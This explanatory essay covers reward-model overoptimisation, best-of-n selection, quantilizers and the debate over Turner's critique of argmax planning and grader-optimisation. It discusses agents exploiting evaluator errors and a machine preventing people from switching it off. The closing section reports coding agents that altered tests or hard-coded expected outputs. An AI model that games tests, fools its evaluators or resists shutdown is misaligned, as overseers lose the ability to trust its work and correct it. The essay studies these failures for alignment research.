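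They described the amount of selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n they used

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score and letting u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The position of a single sampled answer has density 1, while the position of the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over the winner's positions gives the formula. It is exact if no two answers ever tie, and otherwise an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero for every n. Without ties, the divergence grows slowly, from 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10.0 at n = 60,000.

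With d for the square root of the divergence, the following curve fitted the gain in gold score:

gain = d(α − βd).

The gain rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls back to zero at d = α/β. If it peaked at d = 2, for example, the best n would be about 148, and the gain would return to zero at about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

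Gao and colleagues link α to random error, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the gold score's eventual decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

This decline is puzzling if errors are light-tailed, as they seem to be. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normal. The larger model's were ambiguous, but its scores for text written by a language model were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores mediocre options with a lot of noise and all others exactly. The errors average zero and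 have light tails, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options.

### When more samples hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so if it rises and then falls, it can't rise again. This makes the best n easy to find for anyone who can measure true reward on a sample of answers. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, requires such measurements.

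They also tested *soft best-of-n*, which replaces the argmax with softmax sampling from the n scored answers. In one test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, softmax sampling with a well-chosen temperature gave an average true reward around 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. If the proxy is misleading from the start, the best setting is not to select at all.

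No rule can fully compensate for a poor reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared selection rules with an ideal chooser and proved a limit that depends on how rare the ideal chooser's answers are. If it concentrates on 1 in 100 of the language model's answers, then for every selection rule there are cases where the rule falls short by at least

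¼ × √100 = 2.5

times the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the rare answers that selection favours. Best-of-n also provably gets worse when n is too large. Huang and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this by penalising large increases in the probability of any answer. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems did not fall as n grew, while that of best-of-n did.

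Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that rule too conservative because it penalises good unusual answers along with bad ones. They adjust each answer's score instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on the language model's typical answers, and its prediction error serves as a measure of how unfamiliar a new answer is. The selection rule takes the highest value of

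reward score − λ × prediction error.

They trained this penalty on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
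| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, the best rule ignores the reward model and picks the most familiar answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, including the reward model halves the accuracy at n = 512. The penalty has a narrower effect than its name suggests. In the examples that Yu and colleagues discuss, it favours answers in the required format, which may explain some of the improvement. It moved one long, wrong answer to 996th out of 1,000, after the reward model had ranked it first.

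How much selection a reward model can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true quality of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. They prove that, after learning from M comparisons, no rule with divergence K can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so however hard a rule selects, it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among those. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is why the limit has this form. It rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

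In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, √(log M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly with M than that it follows the square root form.

The proof also covers a proxy that applies Smith and Winkler's adjustment for the optimizer's curse, scoring each answer by its expected true quality given all the data. With this proxy, selecting harder never lowers expected quality, though it can stop helping. If selecting harder does lower expected quality, that is a sign that the scores differ from the quality a well-informed judge would expect, as real reward models' scores do on unfamiliar answers.

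### Quantilizers and their bound

These methods try to improve the scores or find the point where selection starts to make results worse. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what a planner can guarantee when nobody knows where the scores are wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her answer, the *quantilizer*. Her abstract gives the example of a maximiser that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

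A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a a probability p(a). This could be how often people carry out that plan, for instance. The quantilizer ranks plans by score and keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to base probability:

p_q(a) = p(a)/q for plans in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest.

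A plan on the boundary may get only part of its share of the probability. With q = 1, a quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches argmax over the plans with nonzero base probability.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost of plan a that the evaluator leaves out, such as a market crash. No plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so

Σ p_q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

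The proof makes no assumption about the evaluator, and nobody has to know which plans are costly.

Suppose the base distribution contains a million equally likely plans and exactly one is catastrophic, a risk of one in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans. If the catastrophic plan is among them, the risk is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the base risk, as the bound allows; otherwise the risk is zero. Argmax always picks the catastrophic plan if it has the highest score.

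Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An answer must be among the n draws to be selected, so best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore have the same worst-case guarantee, but the quantilizer scores higher on average, 2.67 compared with 2.51 if scores are standard normal. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any rule that obeys a given limit on how much more likely each plan can become. Under such a limit, a planner does best by giving the highest-scoring plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until all the probability is assigned.

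Limiting KL divergence, as developers often do when training language models, doesn't give the same protection. Suppose one in a hundred million of a model's answers scores above 10,000. After retraining, one in a thousand does, and the model otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average score with a divergence of only about 0.01, but it makes those answers 100,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with as little divergence as one likes.

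### Is satisficing safer?

A satisficer also avoids taking the highest score. If it draws plans from the base distribution until one passes its threshold, it is equivalent to a quantilizer with q equal to the share of plans that pass. If 1% of plans pass, the bound of one in 10,000 applies to it too.

The two rules differ when good plans are scarce. If only one plan in a billion passes, the satisficer keeps drawing until it finds one, and the bound on its risk becomes a billion times the base risk, which is too loose to guarantee anything. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 still picks from the top 1% and accepts a worse score. So a threshold is safe only when it is easy to meet. By Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a very demanding threshold doesn't even produce better plans when errors are heavy-tailed.

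Most satisficers consider options in the order they come up, rather than drawing them from a trusted distribution. Simon's house seller considers offers as they arrive, and a machine considers plans as its search generates them. A powerful search might generate an extreme plan first. If the task is to make a thousand paperclips, a plan that makes a trillion also passes, and so does a plan to build a maximiser to do the task.

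A machine with a modest goal may also use extreme methods. If people might switch the machine off before it finishes, preventing them from doing so makes success more likely, whether the goal is a thousand paperclips or a trillion. Requiring at least a 99.9999% chance of success could rule out every plan that leaves people in control. Quantilizing reduces this danger only if plans to disable people are rare in the base distribution.

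### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution makes catastrophic plans very unlikely and good plans reasonably common. Records of what people do are the obvious source for this distribution. For routine tasks, they plausibly meet the first condition, because people do these tasks every day without disaster, but confirming this is harder. To be 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million, an investigator needs about three million independent trials without one. For a new kind of task, there may be no trials.

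In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model that imitates people, and its mistakes would weaken the bound. If people choose a catastrophic plan once in a million times but the model does so once in 10,000, then q = 0.01 allows a risk of up to 1%. Many harms also come from effects that people can't foresee, so a plan may look ordinary and still be very harmful. The bound covers such plans because it uses the actual harm they do, but the investigator can't estimate the base risk by reading the plans.

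### Repeated use

A one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe is small for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%, compared with 1% when sampling from the base distribution.

Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is riskier because the increases in probability can multiply. If each of three steps can become 100 times as likely, the whole sequence can become 100³ = 1,000,000 times as likely, and a base risk of one in a million may become a certainty. The usual fix is to quantilize once over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 100 however many steps a plan has. This requires a good base distribution over complete plans, which a model of individual actions may not provide, because a series of individually normal actions can add up to a plan that no person would carry out.

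### Lost performance

Quantilizers give up some performance for their guarantee. If base plans have standard normal scores, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average score | Largest possible increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.001 multiplies the worst-case risk by 100 but doesn't quite double the score. This is a good argument for moderate selection when ordinary human plans are nearly good enough. It doesn't help with a problem that people would solve once in a billion attempts, because a q small enough to find the solution makes the bound on risk useless.

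One critic goes further and regards a quantilizer as a perfect optimizer with a limit on how many bits it can use to specify a plan. Selecting the top 1% (q = 0.01) gives it log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a small enough q could select any short program, including one for a dangerous maximiser. But 6.6 bits is very little, and nobody who wanted safety would use random programs as the base distribution. The criticism applies to quantilizers with a tiny q, which already lack a useful guarantee.

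### The case for soft optimisation

*Soft optimisation* is a broader term for rules that favour high-scoring plans without requiring the highest. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that many more evaluators are good enough for a soft optimiser than for an argmax. An argmax over a vast plan space needs an evaluator that is right about almost every plan, including strange ones that nobody has tested. A soft optimiser needs accuracy only on the plans it is likely to choose, which resemble those on which the designers could train and test the evaluator.

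On this approach, the evaluator's expected error determines how hard to select. With a more accurate evaluator, a system can select harder and become more capable while the damage from errors stays roughly constant. Plans that the evaluator overrates still have an advantage, but it is limited. Aouad and colleagues give a practical example, relating the useful amount of selection to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their result depends on how the errors behave, whereas Taylor's bound holds for any errors.

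Under any such rule, developers who control q will also be tempted to lower it, because doing so can raise scores. Deriving q from the evaluator's measured error gives them a reason not to, unlike setting it arbitrarily. But the scores would rise immediately, while an increase in risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could go unnoticed for hundreds of decisions.

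## Turner's case against maximising over all plans, and the replies

Quantilizers limit how hard a planner selects for a high score. In a series of essays in 2022, Alex Turner argued that designers shouldn't build agents that aim at a high score at all. He criticised two designs. In one, the agent scores every possible plan and carries out the highest-scoring one. In the other, which he calls *grader-optimisation*, the agent's main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. An agent can have both features, but they cause different problems, and several replies to Turner apply to only one of them.

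### Scoring every possible plan

Turner's example of the first design is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. The score of a plan is

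Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward the plan earns if q describes the world),

summed over all those programs. A plan here includes what to do after each possible observation. AIXI scores every plan up to some time limit, takes the first action of the best one, and then recalculates.

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one, or 80% of the total. A plan that earns 5 in the first program's world and nothing in the second's is worth 4 on average, so AIXI chooses it over a plan that earns 3 in both. No computer can run the full calculation, but theorists use AIXI to set aside the complications of limited computing power. Turner thinks this simplification leaves them studying something different. He agrees with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, that AIXI is brute-force search, which resembles intelligence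 only in the infinite limit.

His argument against this design has four steps:

1. The agent carries out whichever possible plan its evaluator scores highest.
2. If the agent can do many things at each step and plans far ahead, some possible plans score very highly without achieving what the designers wanted.
3. For any evaluator that people could realistically build, at least one such plan outscores every plan the designers would accept.
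4. The agent therefore carries out a plan that the designers would reject.

The third step is the hardest to establish. Turner supports it with examples in which designers want an agent to make diamonds.

| How the evaluator scores a plan | A plan that could score too highly |
|---|---|
| Enhanced humans think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds it will produce | One that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
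| A model predicts the world in 100 years and a formula counts the diamonds | One that makes diamonds only for the moment of the count, or exploits an error in the model |
| A humanlike concept of "diamond" responds to the predicted outcome | One that makes objects which trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

Turner expects the same trouble with petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He argues that if even these tasks are hard to specify safely, the difficulty comes from the design, not the complexity of human values. Adding a rule that gives suspicious plans a very low score doesn't help much, because the rule becomes part of the evaluator and must also be right about every plan.

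The problem grows with the plan space. If the evaluator wrongly gives a high score to one plan in a billion, we would expect about one such plan with four options at each of 15 steps, and about 1,100 with 20 steps. An agent comparing three plans drawn at random would almost never include one. An argmax over all plans selects one whenever it has the highest score, and so does a method like A*, which can find the highest-scoring plan without listing the others.

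Turner concedes that not every use of argmax is dangerous. A correspondent pointed out that if an evaluator gave a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, the agent would do exactly that. Turner replied with the narrower claim that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that does what its designers want in the real world by finding a plan they could not have specified. He also accepts that some evaluators might be safe to maximise in theory, and that the problem should be mild for an agent with only a few simple actions.

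### Wanting a high evaluation

Turner's argument against grader-optimisation starts from the agent's motive:

1. The agent's main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator.
2. Some plans get a high output without achieving what the evaluator is supposed to measure.
3. These plans serve the agent's aim as well as honest plans do, or better.
4. A capable agent can work out how the evaluator judges plans, and so can find them.
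5. As the agent becomes more capable, it increasingly chooses plans that fool the evaluator.

Such an agent may consider only ten plans, but it looks for ones the evaluator is likely to misjudge. Brute-force search finds the evaluator's errors only because it considers every plan.

Turner illustrates the motive with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can make him care about one of two things. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. At first, the two act alike. But evaluation-child rates his plans using a mental model of his mother, and he notices that plans involving the gym teacher get higher ratings because she has a crush on him. He starts spending time near the gym instead of studying. Later he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard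 with his head at a particular angle gets a rating of ten million, while a good day at school gets 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't working hard.

The mother never sees the symbols, because the child is exploiting a model in his own head. The argument is therefore not about an agent tampering with the equipment that scores it. It also doesn't rule out using an evaluator to reward an agent during training, which Turner accepts as long as the trained agent doesn't end up wanting high evaluations.

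After some readers misunderstood him, Turner added that a planner can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimiser. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is still trying to have fun with his brother. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Another of his examples contrasts a man who tries to recover stolen diamonds with a grader-optimiser, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to learn how to deceive himself.

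Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. One reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner answers that this stops being true when the inventor knows how the judge decides and designs plans to exploit that. The Go experiments support him, since Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo despite being a much weaker player. But they had trained the adversary solely to win, so the result shows how vulnerable a strong evaluator can be to a search for its errors, without showing whether an ordinary planner would search for them.

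He also appeals to the *non-adversarial principle*, which holds that designers should not build a system containing a computation that searches for ways to defeat them. In a grader-optimiser, one part searches for plans that fool the evaluator, and the evaluator has to detect them. Even if the evaluator is never fooled, both parts have wasted computation. Turner's companion essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, concludes that an evaluator robust enough to withstand this search is unnecessary as well as extremely hard to build.

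### Values that don't have to be exact

An agent that doesn't aim at evaluations needs some other motivation. Turner describes values as influences on decisions, or *shards*, that become active in particular situations. Someone who values sweets might have thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for sweets on sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. If we delete one tendency, or make another start at a slightly higher level of hunger, the person still values sweets. Turner calls such influences "nonrobust" because they would give absurd results if someone searched for whatever activated them most strongly. He argues that this doesn't matter, because the person uses the influences to guide a search and never searches for inputs that maximise them.

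His story of value-child's first day at school shows how this might work. The boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that the conversation will make him daydream about the game in maths. He sets himself the subgoal of getting away, and asks a classmate about a homework problem as an excuse. This is close to means-ends analysis, since he tries to reduce the difference between the day he expects and the day he wants without comparing all the ways he could spend the morning.

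An agent like this can still make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child might make such an error, but said he would not be looking for it. A *reflective* agent, which can think about its own thinking, would also try to avoid such errors. If it wants diamonds and predicts that a certain line of thought would only trick it into expecting diamonds, it has a reason not to pursue that line.

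Vivek Hebbar suggested a way to make this precise. The agent can treat "search widely and take the highest-scoring plan" as a plan and score it too. If the evaluator contains information about its own weaknesses, it will predict that the search would find an error, and give the plan a low score. The agent can therefore use an evaluator that would be unsafe to maximise to decide against maximising it. Turner liked the idea but saw no need for Hebbar's further assumption that the evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal measure of value. The idea also requires the evaluator to assess its own reliability well. KataGo makes confident predictions just before it loses a ring of stones, which shows that even a strong evaluator may fail to do this.

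Turner also sketched a diamond-seeking planner in code. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The planner still selects for its evaluator's score, even though it never takes an argmax over all plans. After 100 rounds it may have evaluated 500 changes, and it is more likely to adopt those that the evaluator overrates. The final plan's safety depends on which changes the planner generates and how long it continues.

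### Could a restrained planner compete?

Wei Dai, who writes about alignment, objected that an agent that doesn't maximise, or come as close to it as possible, would lose to an equally resourced agent that does, for example in economic competition. If so, safety would require giving up an advantage that less careful developers would keep.

Turner thought maximising over all plans was backwards. An agent that considers every plan must protect its evaluator from all of them, including those most likely to fool or manipulate it. An agent with limited resources does better to exclude large parts of the plan space and think about more promising plans.

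Dai asked whether such an agent would still be taking the argmax over the plans it had left open. Turner replied that he seldom considers more than three plans, and that most of the work is in generating them. He had been criticising argmax over the whole plan space. He also thought that describing ordinary reasoning as a restricted argmax obscures how that reasoning works.

Results from game-playing programs give both sides some support. AlphaZero competed with Stockfish while examining far fewer positions per second, so a selective planner can hold its own against one that considers many more options. But KataGo plays better with more search, and a developer under competitive pressure would want that improvement. Competition may therefore reward searching somewhat more than a rival does, without ever requiring maximisation over all plans.

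Dai's second objection is more troubling for Turner's alternative. People search very little by the standards of AIXI, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across as many dangerous ideas. It might find more if it tried to think of things no human had thought of. Turner answered that in most of these cases someone was trying to deceive the victim. Dai replied that many harmful ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but didn't think this affected his case against argmax and grader-optimisation.

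He was right about that, because the objection doesn't make either design safer. It does weaken the assumption that an agent will be safe if it considers only a few plans and isn't looking for errors. Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems could evaluate any plan safely or at least know which plans are dangerous to think about.

He also drew a comparison with charitable funders, who receive proposals from applicants, some of whom will exploit any weakness in the evaluation. Funders respond by improving their evaluations, and nobody calls the system doomed. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since applicants with their own motives already exist, but said that someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be unwise to fill it with applicants who cared only about the funder's rating.

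### Where a few good plans come from

Rohin Shah accepted that an agent searching a large space for high scores will tend to find the evaluator's errors. But he objected to the conclusion that designers should choose something else, arguing that the alternative has a similar problem.

If an agent considers only two or three plans, earlier learning or some process of thought must already have selected them strongly, since two or three random plans would be useless. If that selection favoured the wrong thing, choosing among so few plans would not help. Shah's point also applies to the traveller who considers only the bus, the taxi and the train. Those options are safe because of how the traveller came to think of them, not because there are only three.

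Shah asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, an AI developer might reward a system for making diamonds but sometimes mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing. The system could then learn to value pictures. Or it could learn to value pretty, transparent stones and fill the world with clear quartz. Turner's own proposal faces this risk, because it tries to instil a diamond value by rewarding a trained model whenever it collects diamonds.

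Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Two people can love their mothers in slightly different ways, and both still love them. But a large error by an evaluator on a single plan can be enough to ruin the result. Shah answered that he had never claimed values must be perfect. He was worried that the agent would value the wrong object, such as pictures instead of diamonds, and pursue it just as capably. He added that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't find and exploit its errors.

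Small variations in values may well be harmless, but Turner's sweets example doesn't show how often training would produce large variations. Shah's standard for an evaluator is weaker than being right about every plan, but nobody knows how to check that an agent more capable than its designers can't find an error in the evaluator.

They also disagreed about the non-adversarial principle. Shah argued that it counts against both designs if we include the people in the system. Designers try to instil a value that matches what they want, while the agent looks for outcomes that satisfy the value it actually has. If the two differ, the designers and the agent work against each other, as an evaluator and a grader-optimiser do.

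If we leave the people out, he argued, the conflict disappears from both. The man who only wants to believe that he has diamonds isn't working against himself when he tries to deceive himself, because he never wanted the diamonds. To avoid mistakes, he might even study whether he would still be the same person after someone put electrodes in his brain. An agent that wants diamonds would have similar puzzles. If a cheaper process leaves impurities, the agent has to decide how impure a crystal can be and still count as a diamond.

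Turner answered that the diamond-seeker wants to avoid errors about diamonds, while the grader-optimiser wants to find errors in the evaluator. This difference matters to the designers if they wanted diamonds and meant the evaluator to measure them. It matters less if training gave the diamond-seeker the wrong idea of a diamond, because avoiding errors then helps it pursue the wrong thing.

Shah also thought that a good evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as rate the finished plan, and could favour plans that make the evaluator wiser before the agent becomes more capable. Another commenter pointed out that the best plan for improving the evaluator would then have to score higher than *every* plan for fooling it, or the agent would choose to fool it instead. Shah accepted this condition. He concluded overall that it is unclear which design is better, whereas Turner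 thought grader-optimisation should be abandoned.

### Brains also evaluate plans

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, said at first that people choose plans more or less by optimising for an evaluator's output. He also didn't think, at the time, that anyone could build a general AI that works differently. If he was right, Turner's advice would rule out every capable agent.

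Byrnes later separated two claims. The first is that something in a person's brain evaluates plans and the person does what feels like a good idea, which is almost true by definition. The second is that the person thinks about that feeling and tries to produce as much of it as possible, which is true of a hedonist but not of people in general. Turner found nothing to disagree with. Their discussions led to the clarification about choosing a day out with his brother, and he blamed much of the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing.

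One of Byrnes's objections still applies after the clarification. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and an AI directly values "diamonds" as it understands them. If its concept differs from the programmer's, the AI will regard some plans as excellent ways of making diamonds that the programmer would call exploiting a loophole. The AI isn't fooling itself, so it has no reason to hold back. Turner's design removes the conflict between parts of the AI, but the AI can still conflict with the programmer, which is also Shah's concern.

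The comparison with brains led other readers to ask whether generating plausible plans and favouring the good ones amounts to argmax. In one commenter's formulation, M(p) is the probability that the planner thinks of plan p, u(p) is the plan's score, and the planner chooses new probabilities Π(p) to maximise

Σ Π(p) · u(p) − KL(Π, M),

where KL(Π, M) is the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to M(p) × exp(u(p)). So a planner that samples can be described as a maximiser, but it maximises over ways of dividing up the probability, not over plans.

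Suppose an ordinary plan scores 0 and comes to mind 99.9% of the time, while a bizarre plan comes to mind 0.1% of the time.

| Score of the bizarre plan | Chance that the sampler chooses it | Chance under argmax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 100% |
| 10 | 96% | 100% |

The sampler can tolerate a moderate error in the evaluator but not a very large one. Another reader gave the example of a language model writing 600 tokens in praise of a company. If the model writes five essays and a classifier picks the most positive, the result will probably be readable, whereas a search over every possible text might select one that just repeats the word "good". Turner's distinction between evaluating a few plausible plans and searching for the highest possible evaluation is therefore sound. But the protection from evaluating only a few plans depends on how large the evaluator's errors are on those plans.

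### Capturing the benefits of planning

One critic raised the more practical objection that if searching for high-scoring plans is an effective way to build capable systems, people will do it unless someone persuades them not to. Researchers would then need a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger, and telling designers to avoid the search wouldn't provide one.

Turner said he wanted to avoid only designs that force an evaluator to withstand every plan an agent can imagine, not planning itself. He conceded that he had no proposal for getting all the benefits of search without the risks, and that a value-child with bad values would still kill people. His argument gives designers a reason to look for other kinds of planner, but his sketches of one were speculative, and he had not shown that such a planner would perform as well.

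The same critic thought the open-endedness of the task didn't matter if the evaluator existed only in the agent's head. Turner disagreed, because the plan space grows exponentially with the number of steps and more can happen in the real world than in a video game. He suggested that it is probably much harder to find a game position that manipulates the person judging it than to find a real situation that plays on that person's fears and desires.

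### The argmin in Ruthenis's planner

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes how an agent that starts with many separate tendencies might end up pursuing a single goal. Turner objected specifically to the role of maximisation in its argument, so it can serve as a test of whether an alignment argument depends on maximisation.

Ruthenis starts with an agent that training has equipped with a model of the world and many *heuristics*, here meaning simple rules that recommend an action when they detect some feature of the situation. Training then adds a general-purpose search. The search takes a world model and a set of target values, such as "spiders within two metres: none", and returns the actions predicted to bring the world as close to those values as possible:

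actions = argmin over all available actions of the distance between predicted and target values.

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Training improves the agent in small steps. It won't connect the search directly to the training reward, because that would bypass the heuristics and lose the knowledge they contain.
2. Instead, the heuristics set goals for the search.
3. The search learns what each heuristic tends to achieve and represents it as a goal.
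4. These goals conflict and take time to consult one by one, so the agent combines them into fewer, more abstract goals.
5. The result depends on the order in which it combines them, and will probably differ from the training reward.
6. In the limit, the agent becomes a *wrapper-mind*, which uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal.

Ruthenis illustrates the combining step with a man who grew up enjoying expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he concludes that he values signs of high status, and would now exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Another example shows why order matters. Someone in a country with few spiders enjoys reading about them and looking at pictures, and decides that they like spiders. After moving to a country full of spiders, they find that they are afraid of them and conclude that they like spiders at a distance. If they had grown up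 in the second country, they might have decided that spiders are neat but frightening.

Turner objected to the argmin, suspecting that the dangers of grader-optimisation returned later in the argument because Ruthenis had built in a perfect minimiser at the start. Ruthenis replied that the search doesn't go through all relevant plans, and cited Wentworth's grocery shopper, who works from constraints. The *problem specification*, the description of the task that the search receives, includes how long to think, how detailed the predictions should be and how hard to optimise. Buying ice cream, for example, calls for far less thought than a matter of life and death.

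Turner asked what "how hard to optimise" meant. Ruthenis listed a threshold for a good enough plan, the required chance of success and how well the plan should withstand surprises. He agreed that the argmin was somewhat misleading, because the search is also meant to minimise mental effort. But he didn't think the argmin was central, since his original idea of the search hadn't included it and the argument had still worked. Turner said the assumption still needed a prominent warning.

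Including effort in the specification only partly answers the objection. Suppose a plan's score is its distance from the target plus 0.01 for each unit of thought, and lower scores are better. A planner can find a plan that misses by 3 after 10 units, or one that misses by 1 after 1,000 units. The totals are 3.1 and 11, so it should stop at the first plan. But it can't calculate the second total without doing the thinking or predicting its result. Callaway and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their route-planning study. A real planner would need a rougher rule for stopping, and then the argmin would no longer describe what it does.

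Penalising search effort doesn't correct a faulty prediction, either. If the search quickly finds a plan that the world model wrongly predicts will hit the target exactly, stopping early means choosing that plan.

### The argument without the argmin

Most of Ruthenis's argument still works if we replace the argmin with a search that returns the first plan predicted to come close enough to the target.

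| Step | With a good-enough search |
|---|---|
| Heuristics set the search's goals | Survives, because it depends on how training proceeds |
| The search learns what the heuristics achieve | Survives if the search is capable enough to be useful |
| The agent combines its goals | Survives in part, because combining stops when the remaining conflicts are tolerable |
| Order affects the result | Survives, and may matter more if the agent keeps the first workable combination |
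| The final goals differ from the training reward | Survives |
| The agent pursues one goal as hard as it can | Doesn't follow |

The claim that an agent will eventually become a wrapper-mind depends on Ruthenis's premise that this structure is the most efficient "at the limit of optimality". A good-enough search may never approach that limit. Ruthenis also allows that an agent might end up with a short list of values, or might refuse to combine them further. Turner also saw no reason why the heuristics would lose control to the search, an objection that applies with or without the argmin.

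Ruthenis worries that an AI given some concern for humanity might decide that it valued people only as an example of something more abstract, then trade them for a better example, as the man trades his cars for yachts. A maximiser would make the trade whenever it found something that scored higher. A good-enough planner whose situation already met its threshold would have no reason to look for a replacement. But if it had to choose again, and the replacement also met the threshold, nothing in its values would favour keeping the people. Removing the maximisation therefore makes the AI less likely to make the trade, but it leaves the indifference to people, which comes from the abstract goal.

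Ruthenis's own proposal for alignment resembles Wentworth's. Researchers would remove the heuristics that act as early values, find a concept such as human values or corrigibility in the world model, and make that concept the search's only goal. This deliberately creates a wrapper-mind, so Turner's warning about strong optimisation applies unless the search is reliably limited or the concept can withstand such optimisation.

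### Do trained agents pursue scores?

In 2022, Turner thought that designers shouldn't build grader-optimisers and expected that training wouldn't produce them. Later evidence is mixed. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined learned entirely from rewards, yet it chose between routes by how strongly each was active in the network, not by the reward each would earn. So an agent can learn from a score without using that score to plan. But this network is small, plays only one game, and cannot represent the process that trained it.

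Language-model agents can read about evaluations and investigate how a particular one works. Some coding agents told to make a program pass its tests have changed the tests or written code that outputs only the answers the tests expect. Training can therefore produce agents that raise a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. This makes Turner's expectation look less secure than it did in 2022.

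An agent may game a test for several reasons. It may want a high score for its own sake. It may want to complete the task and assume that this only requires passing the tests. It may want something else that a high score would help it get, such as continued use by its developers. Or it may have no further goal, because such tricks were rewarded so often in training that they became a habit. Similarly, a student who studies the marking scheme before an exam might love the subject, want a job or have been taught to revise that way.

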